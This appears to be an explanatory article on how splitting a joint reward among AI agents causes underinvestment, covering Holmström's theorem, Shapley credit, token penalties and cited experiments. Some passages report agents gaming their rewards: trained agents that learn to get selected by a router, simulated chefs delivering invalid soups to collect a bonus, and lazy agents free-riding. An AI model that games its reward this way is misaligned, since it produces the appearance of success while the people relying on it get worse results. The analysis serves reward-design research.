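# How rewarding AI agents for their share of a joint result makes them underinvest in it

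## Agents, joint value and private cost

When several AI agents work on one task, they often produce a single result, and the designer has to turn its value into a separate reward for each agent. *CoRe-Code* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to plan and another to write code, with the shared goal of a working program. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes an agent's actions more likely when high reward follows them. A plan cannot be run, so its quality is hard to check by itself. The coder therefore writes several programs from each plan, and the planner receives a reward based mainly on the share of test cases those programs pass, with a further reward for efficient code. The coder stays frozen while the planner learns, and is trained afterwards.

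The planner in this system learns from the full test result. Suppose a designer instead gave each agent half the score, minus a penalty for the tokens (word fragments) it wrote. An extra paragraph of planning that catches an edge case would raise the joint score, but the planner would bear the whole penalty for writing it and receive only half the gain. If the penalty were more than half the gain but less than all of it, the planner would get a higher reward by leaving the paragraph out, and the program would be worse.

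A designer therefore has to decide who gets the credit and work out what that credit will make each agent do. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, posed the second problem in general form, asking which rewards will produce a high value for the whole system when individual agents pursue them. They also pointed out that a regulator of a human economy can only add incentives to whatever people already want, whereas the designer of artificial agents writes their rewards from scratch.

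### Value, effort and cost

Write e1, ..., en for the efforts of n agents. Team value, V(e1, ..., en), is the worth of the joint result as a function of all those efforts. Private cost, c(ei) for agent i, is what effort costs the agent that makes it. Efficient effort means the efforts that maximise team value minus the sum of all private costs, a difference called the surplus. When V and the costs are smooth, efficiency requires that each agent's last bit of effort add as much team value as it costs:

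∂V/∂ei = c′(ei)

An agent that pursues its own reward makes a different comparison. Its marginal share, αi, is the part of an extra unit of team value that reaches the agent whose effort produced it, and the agent gains from further effort only until

αi · ∂V/∂ei = c′(ei)

With a marginal share of one, an agent stops adding effort at the point that is best for the team. Fractional credit is any reward scheme that gives the agents a marginal share below one. Under it, an agent stops too early, when more effort would still add more to the team's joint value than it costs.

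*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) builds this comparison into a text game. Two agents each face a decision in which one option is unsafe in a way that only the other agent can uncover. An agent can either answer a local question, worth 0.35 to it, or give that up and pay a fee to uncover its partner's hazard. In a controlled version, a script plays the partner, so the team succeeds if the agent helps and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 in total. At a fee of 0.20, helping costs the agent 0.55, the fee plus the forgone 0.35. The team gains 0.45 on net, but an agent entitled to half of the team's success would receive only 0.50 for helping, so it does better to answer its own question.

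### What "effort" means for a trained agent

Economists already use "effort" loosely. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, warns against taking the word literally. It can mean the service of a lawyer, a doctor or a chief executive, provided that the agent finds the service privately costly beyond some base level. For language agents, Malenfant lists tokens, latency and compute as costs, and also counts forgone local reward. These costs don't imply that the agent feels strain. A trained agent "invests" in a task when its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, leads it to actions that help the joint result and lower some other part of its reward. It "chooses" less effort when training has shifted the policy towards actions with a lower private cost. A language model can also respond to payoffs stated in its prompt with no further training, as the models do in Malenfant's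 controlled version.

A cost is private only if it lowers the agent's own reward. *CoRe-Code* rewards agents for tests passed and for the efficiency of the resulting program, and does not penalize long plans. A long plan costs money to whoever runs the computers but doesn't lower the planner's reward, so the planner has no private cost to avoid by skimping. A length penalty would create one, as would a second task with its own reward that competed for the same limited number of steps.

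### From team value to individual rewards

Four schemes for turning team value into rewards recur in the literature:

- A team reward gives every agent the whole of V.
- A fixed share gives each agent a set fraction of V, for example 1/n.
- Shapley credit gives each agent its added value averaged over all the orders in which the team could be assembled.
- A difference reward gives each agent V minus the value the team would have had with that agent's action replaced by a default, such as doing nothing.

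Designers also combine shared and individual rewards. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a planner and its workers that learn from a shared accuracy reward plus a Shapley-based credit for each agent.

Rewards are budget-balanced when they sum exactly to the team's value, V. Fixed shares that add up to one are budget-balanced, and so is Shapley credit. A team reward is not, because it gives each of the n agents the full V, for a total of nV. Difference rewards generally don't sum to V either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a three-agent example in which the team produces 14, the Shapley credits sum to 14 and the difference rewards sum to 15. This may not matter in training, where rewards are only numbers and nobody has to fund them. It matters a lot when the reward is money or computing time, because Holmström proved in 1982 that budget balance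 and efficient effort are in general incompatible when pay can depend only on joint output.

An agent's best choice often depends on what the others do. Efforts are complements if one agent's effort raises the value of another's, as when a careful plan is worth more when the coder is careful too. They are substitutes if one agent's effort lowers the value of another's, as when two agents hunt for the same bug. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Learning agents that reach one stay there. Garrido-Merchán shows that if all agents receive the same reward, have finitely many actions, and change actions one at a time and only when doing so raises the reward, they must reach a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may not be the best one, so a team can get stuck at a worse outcome even when all its agents share the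 same reward.

### Two problems called credit assignment

Researchers use "credit assignment" for two different difficulties. One is the statistical problem of working out from an agent's reward what its own action did. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, describes agents that work through 10 to more than 100 turns and receive one reward at the end. If that reward applies equally to every turn, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Teammates make the problem harder. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) points out that when one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, a single shared reward does not distinguish their contributions.

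The other difficulty is one of incentives, because the action that earns an agent the most reward may not be the best one for the team. Du and colleagues illustrate this with football. Players who care only about winning will pass to a better-placed teammate, but if each player gets a bonus for every goal they score, a player may shoot instead. Better measurement would not solve this, because the player may shoot even when they know exactly how the shot will affect both the score and their bonus.

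Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, call a reward "factored" if an action that raises it also raises team value. A reward has high "learnability" if it responds strongly to the agent's own action compared with everyone else's. A team reward is factored by construction, but its learnability tends to be poor and gets worse as the team grows. A fixed share of team value V, such as half, is also factored if effort is free, because half of V is highest exactly where V is highest. This no longer holds when effort has a private cost, because the agent then weighs half of the value against all of the cost.

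Incentives can also be wrong when agents have no effort cost. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, consider two agents that each propose an answer, and a router that sends out agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's otherwise. A correct answer earns 1. If both are correct, agent 1 contributes nothing, because the system would do just as well without it. Yet a rule that rewards only the agent whose answer is sent out gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.8, so training on that rule teaches agents to get selected. Giving both agents the full reward pushes each policy in the right direction on average, but chance variation in the other agent's answers adds noise to every update. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own answer can reduce this noise without changing the average direction.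 In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments on school mathematics problems, teams of nine agents learned faster from a signal of this kind than from the shared reward, while teams of three showed no clear difference. This fits Tumer and Agogino's point about team size.

Experiments do not always separate the two problems. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, train two simulated chefs in a version of Overcooked where a counter separates them and only one can supply ingredients. A correct soup earns 20 points, split equally. With that reward alone, the chefs have the same interests, but they learned nothing and their average return was 0.0. Adding small bonuses for intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in the pot, raised the average return to 65.6 when the chefs shared the bonuses. When each bonus went only to the chef who performed the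 step, the average return was 0.4.

Incentives clearly caused part of that collapse. One bonus rewarded picking up any cooked soup, whether or not it matched the order. In 150 test episodes with individual bonuses, all 407 soups the chefs delivered were invalid, and nearly all were made with a single onion. Urgun and Gungor then took a repaired reward that penalised invalid soups and moved the supplier's share of the ingredient bonus to the cook, leaving the team total unchanged. Usable ingredient placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. They conclude that the supplier stops supplying once it gets no share of the credit. But the supplier still received half of the 20 points for every correct soup, so supplying would have earned it more if the pair had kept cooking. It lost the immediate reward that could have taught it this, so the second result is at least partly statistical.

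A lazy agent, a team member that learns to contribute little while the others do most of the work, can result from either problem, but the remedies differ. More data or a less noisy signal helps an agent that cannot tell how its effort affects the result. Neither helps an agent whose reward covers half of what its effort adds, because with better information it will settle more precisely on a level of effort that is too low.

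### A two-agent example

A small example removes the statistical problem altogether by letting both agents know exactly what effort does and what it costs. Agents 1 and 2 choose efforts e1 and e2, which cannot be negative. Team value is

V = 6(e1 + e2) + b·e1·e2

and each agent pays a private cost of e²/2 for its own effort e. Costs rise faster than effort: going from 0 to 1 costs 0.5, and going from 11 to 12 costs 11.5. The number b sets how the efforts interact. They are complements if b is positive, substitutes if it is negative, and independent if it is zero. Economists use close relatives of this model for human teams. *Equity Pay in Networked Teams* (2023) has workers choose hidden efforts at a convex cost, meaning one that climbs ever more steeply, and *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024) uses production functions in which cross terms like b·e1·e2 capture the complementarity between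 two agents.

For efficient effort, maximise the surplus

6(e1 + e2) + b·e1·e2 − e1²/2 − e2²/2

Setting its derivative with respect to each effort to zero gives

e1 = 6 + b·e2 and e2 = 6 + b·e1

The left-hand side of each equation is the cost of one more unit of that agent's effort, and the right-hand side is what that unit adds to V. For b between −1 and 1, symmetry implies that both agents should choose e = 6/(1 − b), which gives a surplus of 36/(1 − b). When b is 1 or more, the efforts reinforce each other so strongly that no finite level is best.

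Take b = 0.5. Each agent should choose 12, team value is 6 × 24 + 0.5 × 144 = 216, and each agent pays 12²/2 = 72, so that 72 remains after costs. The other two cases work the same way:

| Efforts | b | Efficient effort, each agent | Team value V | Total private cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.5 | 12 | 216 | 144 | 72 |
| Independent | 0 | 6 | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| Substitutes | −0.5 | 4 | 40 | 16 | 24 |

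Agents can put in more effort than is efficient. In the independent case, raising both efforts from 6 to 12 would double team value to 144, but costs would also rise to 144, leaving no net value. A designer who measured only the joint result would count this as a success.

The interaction term also determines how one agent's shortfall changes the effort that is best for the team from the other. With complements, if agent 1's effort drops from 12 to 6, agent 2's best effort for the team falls from 12 to 9, because its work has less to build on. With substitutes, if agent 1's effort drops from 4 to 2, agent 2's best effort for the team rises from 4 to 5, making up part of the loss.

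## Why a fixed share of the result buys too little effort

Suppose the designer of the two-agent team with b = 0.5 splits team value equally. Each agent receives V/2 and pays its own cost, so agent 1 chooses e1 to maximise

½[6(e1 + e2) + 0.5·e1·e2] − e1²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives

e1 = ½(6 + 0.5·e2) = 3 + 0.25·e2

The middle bracket is the team value added by one more unit of agent 1's effort. Agent 1 stops adding effort when its marginal cost reaches half of that value, and agent 2 faces the same condition with the roles reversed. Both conditions hold only at e1 = e2 = 4, a third of the efficient effort of 12. Compared with the efficient outcome, team value falls from 216 to 56, total cost from 144 to 16, and surplus from 72 to 40.

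At this point neither agent gains by working more. An agent that raised its effort from 4 to 5 would add 8 to team value and receive 4 of it, but its cost would rise by 4.5. The team as a whole would gain 3.5.

Each agent would net 36 instead of 20 at the efficient efforts, but those efforts don't last under an equal split. If agent 2 works at 12, agent 1 does best at 6, which raises its own net reward from 36 to 54 and lowers agent 2's from 36 to 0. Agent 2's best reply to 6 is 4.5, agent 1's best reply to that is 4.125, and the two soon settle close to 4.

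The damage depends on how the efforts interact:

| Efforts | b | Efficient effort | Effort with equal split | Maximum surplus | Surplus with equal split | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 72 | 40 | 56% |
| Independent | 0 | 6 | 3 | 36 | 27 | 75% |
| Substitutes | −0.5 | 4 | 2.4 | 24 | 20.2 | 84% |

When the agents' efforts are independent, they halve their effort but lose only a quarter of the surplus, because the last units of effort add little to it. The loss is larger when their efforts are complements, because each agent's cutback leads the other to cut back further. It is smaller when their efforts are substitutes, because each agent's cutback leads the other to do more.

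### Larger teams

Now take n agents with independent efforts, so that V = 6(e1 + ... + en). Efficient effort is still 6 each, for a surplus of 18 per agent, or 18n in total. With a share of 1/n, an agent works only until its marginal cost equals 6/n, so it chooses e = 6/n. Team value is then n × 6 × 6/n = 36 for a team of any size, and total cost is n × (6/n)²/2 = 18/n. As a fraction of the maximum, the surplus is

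(36 − 18/n) / 18n = 2/n − 1/n²

With equal shares, two agents produce 75% of the possible surplus, four produce 44% and ten produce 19%. Ten agents together put in 6 units of effort, the same as one agent would put in alone if it kept everything it produced. Adding the other nine spreads that effort among more agents without increasing the result.

How quickly effort falls depends on how steeply costs rise. With a cost of e²/2, marginal cost is proportional to effort, so a share of 1/n buys 1/n of the efficient effort. If marginal cost rose with the cube of effort, a half share would still buy 79% of it. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) models the opposite case, in which every unit of effort costs the same and returns diminish. Equilibrium effort is then proportional to (1/n) raised to the power 1/(1 − β), where β measures how slowly returns diminish. At the paper's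 value of β = 0.7 the power is 3.33, and a half share buys about a tenth of the efficient effort. (The paper puts effort in its six-member example at 0.62, but its formula gives about 65, so the scaling is a better guide than that figure.)

### Holmström's theorem

An equal split is only one possible rule. A designer could give unequal shares, vary the shares with the size of the result, or pay a lump sum at a target. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no such rule produces efficient effort if the payments always add up to the team's value. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, fills in the gaps in the original proof. The proof needs these assumptions:

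- Two or more agents choose their efforts independently, and each one's net reward is its payment minus its own private cost.
- Team value rises smoothly with each agent's effort, never at an increasing rate. Private costs rise smoothly, never at a decreasing rate.
- Efficient effort is above zero for every agent and leaves a positive surplus.
- Payments depend only on team value, because nobody can observe individual efforts.
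- Payments sum to team value at every level of V. Some may be negative, so the rule can include fines.

Under these assumptions, no payment rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium.

To sketch the argument, let si(V) be the payment to agent i when the joint result is V, and let its slope si′ be the agent's marginal share. Efficiency requires ∂V/∂ei = ci′, where ei is agent i's effort and ci′ is its marginal cost. The agent's own best choice requires si′ · ∂V/∂ei = ci′. Both conditions can hold only if si′ = 1 for every agent. But the payments sum to V, so their slopes must sum to 1, which is impossible if two or more agents each have a slope of 1.

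Border calls this a "fake proof" because it assumes that the payment rule has a slope. A rule that pays a lump sum for reaching a target has no slope at the target, because the payment jumps there. Such rules matter to designers because a jump placed exactly at the efficient value is the obvious way to penalize a small shortfall heavily. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, states the result only for rules with slopes and remarks that the intuition also applies to rules without them.

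The full argument covers every rule. Suppose some budget-balanced rule did make efficient effort an equilibrium. Each agent, acting alone, could cut its effort just enough to lower team value by a small amount ε. Payments depend only on team value, so they would be the same whichever agent had cut back. The rule can deter agent 1 only if agent 1's payment falls by at least the cost it would save. The same is true of every other agent, so a shortfall of ε must reduce everyone's pay at once.

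At the efficient efforts, marginal cost equals marginal value, so an agent who reduces effort enough to lower team value by ε saves almost exactly ε in cost. To deter all n agents, the rule must therefore cut total pay by about nε when team value falls by ε. But budget balance means that total pay falls by exactly ε, so for a small enough ε, the rule cannot deter everyone.

In the example with b = 0.5, an agent that cuts its effort from 12 to 11.9 lowers team value by 1.2 and saves 1.195 in cost. A rule that deters both agents from doing this must take at least 1.195 from each, or 2.39 in total. Team value has fallen by only 1.2, so the other 1.19 would have to leave the team.

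The theorem rules out full efficiency. Iwata's *Team production and constant share* finds that fixed shares can also achieve any team performance that a budget-balanced rule can, so no cleverer rule of that kind could beat them. With independent efforts, two agents with shares α1 and α2 produce a surplus of 36 − 18(α1² + α2²), which is highest when the shares are equal. The 27 out of 36 in the table is therefore the most that any budget-balanced rule can achieve in that case. Giving agent 1 the whole result restores its effort to 6, but agent 2 stops working and the surplus falls to 18.

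### Where the theorem does not apply

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the problem in 1972, ten years before Holmström's proof. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* recounts their argument that firms exist to monitor people who work in teams. An owner who knows who did what can pay each worker enough to bring out the right effort and keep the rest as profit. This drops the assumption that only the total is observable. In a team of AI agents, the monitor would be a checker that inspects each agent's work and rewards it directly. The checking would take resources, and the rewards would be only as accurate as the checker's judgment. Holmström's solution needs no monitoring and instead drops budget balance, for example with a group bonus that pays nobody if the result falls short.

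The theorem also assumes that agents value reward linearly. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that a balanced budget can support efficient effort if agents dislike risk enough or can pay large enough fines. If the result falls short, one randomly chosen agent pays a heavy fine, which the others divide. Payments still sum to team value, but the risk lowers every agent's expected utility. A harsher version fines everyone except one randomly chosen agent, and works whenever any balanced contract does. Neither version helps with standard reinforcement learning, which maximises average reward, because a lottery that moves reward between agents leaves the average loss from shirking as small as before.

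The free-rider problem also depends on how smoothly the result improves with effort. Suppose a program is worth 1 if both agents run their checks and 0 otherwise, and each check takes effort worth 0.3. With an equal split, an agent whose partner checks gets 0.5 for effort worth 0.3, so it checks too. Both agents checking is therefore an equilibrium, but so is neither checking. Rasmusen explains in a textbook chapter that a sharp threshold like this makes every agent decisive, but that noise in the result, or uncertainty about how much effort it takes, smooths out the threshold and brings the free-rider problem back. Much of what language models do is smooth in this way. For example, another thousand tokens of reasoning make a correct answer somewhat more likely.

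### Without a private cost, the share does not matter

For AI agents, the most important condition for underinvestment is that each agent alone is penalised for its own effort. If V/n is an agent's entire reward, the policy that maximises it also maximises V. Dividing by n may slow learning, as a lower learning rate would, but it gives the agent no reason to stop working early.

With a cost, the agent's reward can be rewritten as

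V/n − c = (1/n)(V − n·c)

The factor in front doesn't affect the agent's choice, so the agent behaves like a sole owner of the result whose effort is n times as burdensome. If ten agents split the result equally, each chooses as if its effort were ten times as burdensome as it is.

Several parts of a training reward can act as such a cost:

- **Length and token penalties.** *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes rewards that combine a checkable score for accuracy with a deduction for long responses. One variant deducts more on easy prompts than on hard ones.
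- **Step costs.** Designers of games and robot simulations often subtract a small amount for every action, so that agents finish quickly.
- **Side tasks.** An agent that spends steps helping loses reward on its own job, as in Malenfant's text game.
- **Penalties for departing from a reference model.** Trainers often deduct reward as a language model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier version, usually the one from which training started.

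The last of these is easy to overlook because people rarely think of it as discouraging effort. With the usual penalty, KL divergence with weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose the reference model performs a helpful action 10% of the time, the action adds 1 to team value, and β = 0.25. An agent should learn to perform the action 86% of the time if it receives the whole gain, but only 45% of the time if it receives half.

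A discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, does not belong on the list. It makes a slow success worth less, but that loss shrinks along with the agent's share, so a smaller share does not change the agent's choice.

The effect of a token penalty also depends on who bears it. *s³* (2026), a method for training swarms of language agents, gives the team a single reward: 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer, minus up to 0.25 depending on how much of its total token allowance the team has used. It waives the penalty when the team fails, so that a failing team gains nothing by quitting early. In a team of four, an agent that uses its full allowance lowers this reward by 0.0625. If every agent receives the full value of success and the full team penalty, using the allowance is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by roughly 6 percentage points. If each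 agent instead received a quarter of the value and bore the 0.0625 penalty for its own tokens, the same work would have to raise that chance by 25 points.

When DeepSeek-AI (2026) trains its model to work in teams, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it also penalises the team as a whole. The penalty depends on the length of the longest chain of steps that had to wait for one another, so an agent working in parallel, off that chain, can do more without adding to the penalty.

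### What token costs do in practice

The same report by DeepSeek-AI contains a detailed account of how effort responds to its price, though for a model working alone. The prompt requests an effort level between 1 and 100, and training deducts a charge per reasoning token that shrinks exponentially as the level rises. If p(ℓ) is the chance of solving a problem with ℓ tokens, a model that maximises this reward stops where

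p′(ℓ) = k/L

where k is the penalty coefficient for the requested level and L is a reference length. This is the marginal condition again, with tokens as effort. If the model received only 1/n of the reward for a correct answer, it would stop where p′(ℓ) = n·k/L. DeepSeek-AI assumes that the benefit of further tokens decays exponentially, falling by a factor of e (about 2.7) every s tokens. On that assumption, a share of 1/n shortens the reasoning by s·ln(n) tokens: 0.7s for two agents and 2.3s for ten.

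Going from level 25 to level 100 made responses about 2.5 times as long and raised average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. Most of the benefit was on hard problems. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on MathArena Apex, a set of difficult competition problems, but by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the model already did well. The last step up to level 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improved results little, so an efficient agent would often skip that extra effort.

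These figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the requested level also appears in the prompt and may change how the model reasons. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) varied the penalty coefficient itself, from 0.2 to 0.5. Token use fell with each increase. Accuracy on AIME25, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 24.9% to 23.1%, a small drop for a test of 30 problems. On the easier MATH500, a moderate penalty raised accuracy to 86.5% by removing redundant steps. In *e1* (2025), a small penalty also shortened responses and raised accuracy above the baseline, while a penalty ten times larger cut responses to fewer than 2,000 tokens on every dataset.

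Writing more tokens does not always mean doing more useful work. *DLER* (2025) cut average response length by more than 70% with no lasting loss of accuracy, and attributed the accuracy losses in earlier work to poor optimisation methods rather than to the length limit. A share that makes agents write less does harm only where the missing tokens would have added more value than they cost to generate. Going by DeepSeek-AI's figures, this is more likely on hard problems than on easy ones.

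None of these experiments varies an agent's share, but Malenfant does so in the version of the text game with a scripted partner. In that version, an agent that maximises its own payoff should help when its share exceeds the local reward it gives up, 0.35, plus the fee k. Malenfant tested this at nine fees. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to helping within 0.013 of the predicted share on average, Nemotron-3 Ultra within 0.024 and Claude Opus 4.8 within 0.030. Sol never helped when helping would have lost it 0.05 and always helped when helping would have gained it 0.05.

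Two other models did not follow the prediction. Muse Spark 1.1 helped more often when its share was larger, but its rate of helping never fell below half. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases in which helping reduced its own payoff. Opus switched accurately near the boundary but still helped in 46.3% of such cases. All of these models could work out which choice had the higher payoff. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. The theory predicts what an agent does if it maximises the reward, and a model that only reads its payoffs in a prompt may be pursuing something else. Training on those payoffs would push it towards the predicted choice.

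### Normalising the reward does not help

Many training methods for language models sample several responses to the same prompt and rescale their rewards before each update, subtracting the average and often dividing by the standard deviation. This cancels the factor 1/n only when the reward is V/n alone, and in that case the factor was already harmless.

Suppose an extra paragraph raises the joint score by 1 and carries a token penalty of 0.6, and training compares one response with the paragraph and one without. If the agent receives half the joint score, the paragraph changes its reward by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. After normalisation, the response with the paragraph scores −1 and the one without it scores +1. Under a team reward, the paragraph changes the reward by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the normalised scores are reversed. Normalisation subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, so it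 cannot change which response scores higher. Under the half share, it leaves the wrong response ahead and widens the gap from 0.1 to 2.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also give costs more weight. When every sampled response succeeds, the responses differ only in their costs, and the division scales even tiny differences in length up to a standard deviation of one. DeepSeek-AI's effort training avoids this by only subtracting the average, but that doesn't change the ratio of share to cost.

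To restore the balance, a designer has to treat the value and cost parts of the reward differently. Multiplying the value part by n works, as does dividing the cost part by n or sharing costs among the agents along with value. Standardising each part separately before adding them also removes the 1/n, because V/n and V are equal once each is divided by its own standard deviation. But how heavily the reward penalises effort then depends on how much the sampled responses happen to vary.

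*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) standardises only the length penalty. Its accuracy reward is 1 for a correct response, 0 for an incorrect one and −1 for one that exceeds the length limit. Correct responses also receive a penalty for length, measured in standard deviations from the average correct response and adjusted for the difficulty of the question. For a given difficulty, a response one standard deviation longer than average receives the same penalty whether that means 50 extra tokens or 5,000. If a designer gave each of two agents half of the accuracy reward, the length penalty would not shrink.

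## Shapley credit and the effort it induces

An equal split rewards an agent as much for its partner's work as for its own. In the six-member team that *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* describes, the architect gains as much from a unit of the lead implementer's effort as from a unit of her own. Shapley credit ties each agent's reward more closely to what that agent adds. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players can earn together. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed group.

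To calculate the credits, a designer needs to know what every smaller team would have produced. Write v(S) for the value that the agents in a group S produce when everyone outside the group makes no effort. For the full team, this is V. Agent i's Shapley credit averages its added value over all n! orders in which the agents could join:

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

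The sum runs over every group S that does not contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S join before agent i when the order is random. In a team of three, an agent has a 1/3 chance of joining first, a 1/3 chance of joining last, and, for each of its two teammates, a 1/6 chance of joining second after that teammate.

Shapley derived the formula from a set of requirements, or axioms. The usual list, as in Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989), has four, and only the Shapley value satisfies all of them:

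- Efficiency: the credits sum to the value of the full team.
- Symmetry: agents that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team's value is the sum of two parts, an agent's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts.

Shapley's original list had only three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, because its efficiency axiom also covered null players. Efficiency here means budget balance, not efficient effort. None of the axioms involves effort or its cost. They take the value of every group as given and determine only how to divide it.

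*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) provides the closest thing to an axiom about incentives. It replaces the null player and additivity axioms with the requirement that an agent's credit must not fall if its marginal contribution to every group rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this requirement along with symmetry and efficiency. Under the Shapley value, an agent therefore never loses credit by becoming more useful to every group, but its credit may rise by less or more than team value does.

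### Efforts in the two-agent example

In the two-agent team, agent 1 adds 6e1 if it joins first and 6e1 + b·e1·e2 if it joins second. Its Shapley credit is the average:

6e1 + b·e1·e2/2

Young's paper also contains a shortcut to this result. Any team value can be written as a sum of terms, each of which requires a particular set of agents, and the Shapley value divides each term equally among the agents it requires. Here 6e1 requires only agent 1, which gets all of it, and the two agents split the joint term b·e1·e2 equally.

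After subtracting its cost of e1²/2, agent 1 does best where

e1 = 6 + (b/2)·e2

Efficiency requires e1 = 6 + b·e2, so the agent takes account of only half of the interaction. Both agents choose e = 6/(1 − b/2), with these results:

| Efforts | b | Efficient effort | Effort with Shapley credit | Maximum surplus | Surplus with Shapley credit | Fraction kept | Fraction kept with equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
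| Complements | 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 72 | 64 | 89% | 56% |
| Independent | 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 100% | 75% |
| Substitutes | −0.5 | 4 | 4.8 | 24 | 23.04 | 96% | 84% |

When the agents' efforts are complements, each agent still does too little. If both work at 12, one more unit of agent 1's effort costs about 12 and adds 12 to team value, but agent 1 gets only 9 of that. The other 3 goes to agent 2 because agent 1's effort makes agent 2's work more valuable. Agent 1 therefore cuts back to 9, agent 2 cuts back in response, and they both settle at 8.

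When the agents' efforts are substitutes, each agent works harder than is good for the team. If both work at 4, one more unit of effort from agent 1 again adds about 4 to team value, which equals its cost, but it raises agent 1's credit by 5. The extra 1 comes out of agent 2's credit. The marginal share is above one, so Shapley credit is not fractional credit in this case.

In all three cases, Shapley credit induces exactly twice the effort of an equal split. If efforts are independent, this advantage grows with the size of the team, because each agent keeps everything it adds. Ten independent agents produce all of the possible surplus on Shapley credit, compared with 19% on equal shares. Shapley credit works much less well when efforts are strong complements. At b = 0.9, it induces effort of only 10.9, compared with an efficient level of 60, and the team gets a third of the possible surplus.

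### An average over teams that never form

The same pattern holds for any team value. An agent's effort affects v(S ∪ {i}), the value with the agent present, but not v(S), the value without it. The reward for a little more effort is therefore the agent's marginal product averaged over every team it could belong to, including a team of one. Each team size gets the same total weight, 1/n.

The agents work only as a full team, so the efficient incentive for each agent is the marginal product of its effort in that team. Shapley credit makes the incentive too weak when an agent's effort is more productive in larger teams, and too strong when it is less productive in them.

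In some teams, nobody can produce anything unless everyone contributes. A pipeline in which every stage has to work comes close to this: a plan without code is worth nothing, and neither is code that needs a missing plan. All the smaller teams then have a value of zero, and Shapley credit is simply V/n, an equal split. Suppose, for example, that team value is 6n times the geometric mean of the efforts:

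V = 6n · (e1 · e2 · ... · en)^(1/n)

With a cost of e²/2, efficient effort is 6 each, as it is with independent efforts. But under Shapley credit each agent chooses 6/n, and the team keeps the same fraction of the surplus as with equal shares and independent efforts, which is again only 19% for ten agents. For such a pipeline, Shapley credit takes much more calculation than an equal split and gives agents the same incentives.

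Duplicated work causes the opposite problem, overinvestment. Suppose several agents can search a program for the same bug. Each search costs 0.3 and independently has a 0.8 probability of finding the bug, which is worth 1 if found. A single search leaves a surplus of 0.5. A second search raises the probability of success to 0.96, adding only 0.16 in value for a cost of 0.3. But with Shapley credit the second agent would receive half of 0.96, or 0.48, so it searches too and the surplus falls to 0.36. A third agent, if available, would receive a third of 0.992, or about 0.33, so it also searches and the surplus falls to 0.09.

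An equal split between two agents does better here. One agent searches, because half of 0.8 is more than 0.3. The other would gain only half of 0.16 by searching, which is less than 0.3, so it doesn't, and the team keeps the full 0.5. Shapley credit therefore doesn't always beat an equal split, though it does in every row of the table.

### Hart and Moore's underinvestment result

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, proved a general result about the case of complements while studying who should own the assets people work with. In their model, people first make investments, such as learning a skill, that are too complex to write into a contract. Later they bargain over the value they can create together, and each receives their Shapley value.

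Their opening example involves a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a special cuisine and then provide a service worth 240 to the tycoon. Nobody else would pay for it, and skippers are easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's boat and the tycoon's business. The three split the 240 equally, and the chef's 80 doesn't cover the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine and the group loses a net gain of 140. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement. They split the 240 two ways, and the chef's 120 makes the skill worth learning.

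Ownership by the chef would also work, but not if the skipper can invest too. Hart and Moore let the skipper spend 100 on studying the history of the local islands, which adds another 240. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would have to split that gain three ways and would not study. Likewise, the chef would not invest if the skipper owned the yacht. Both invest only if the tycoon owns it, even though the tycoon has no investment to make.

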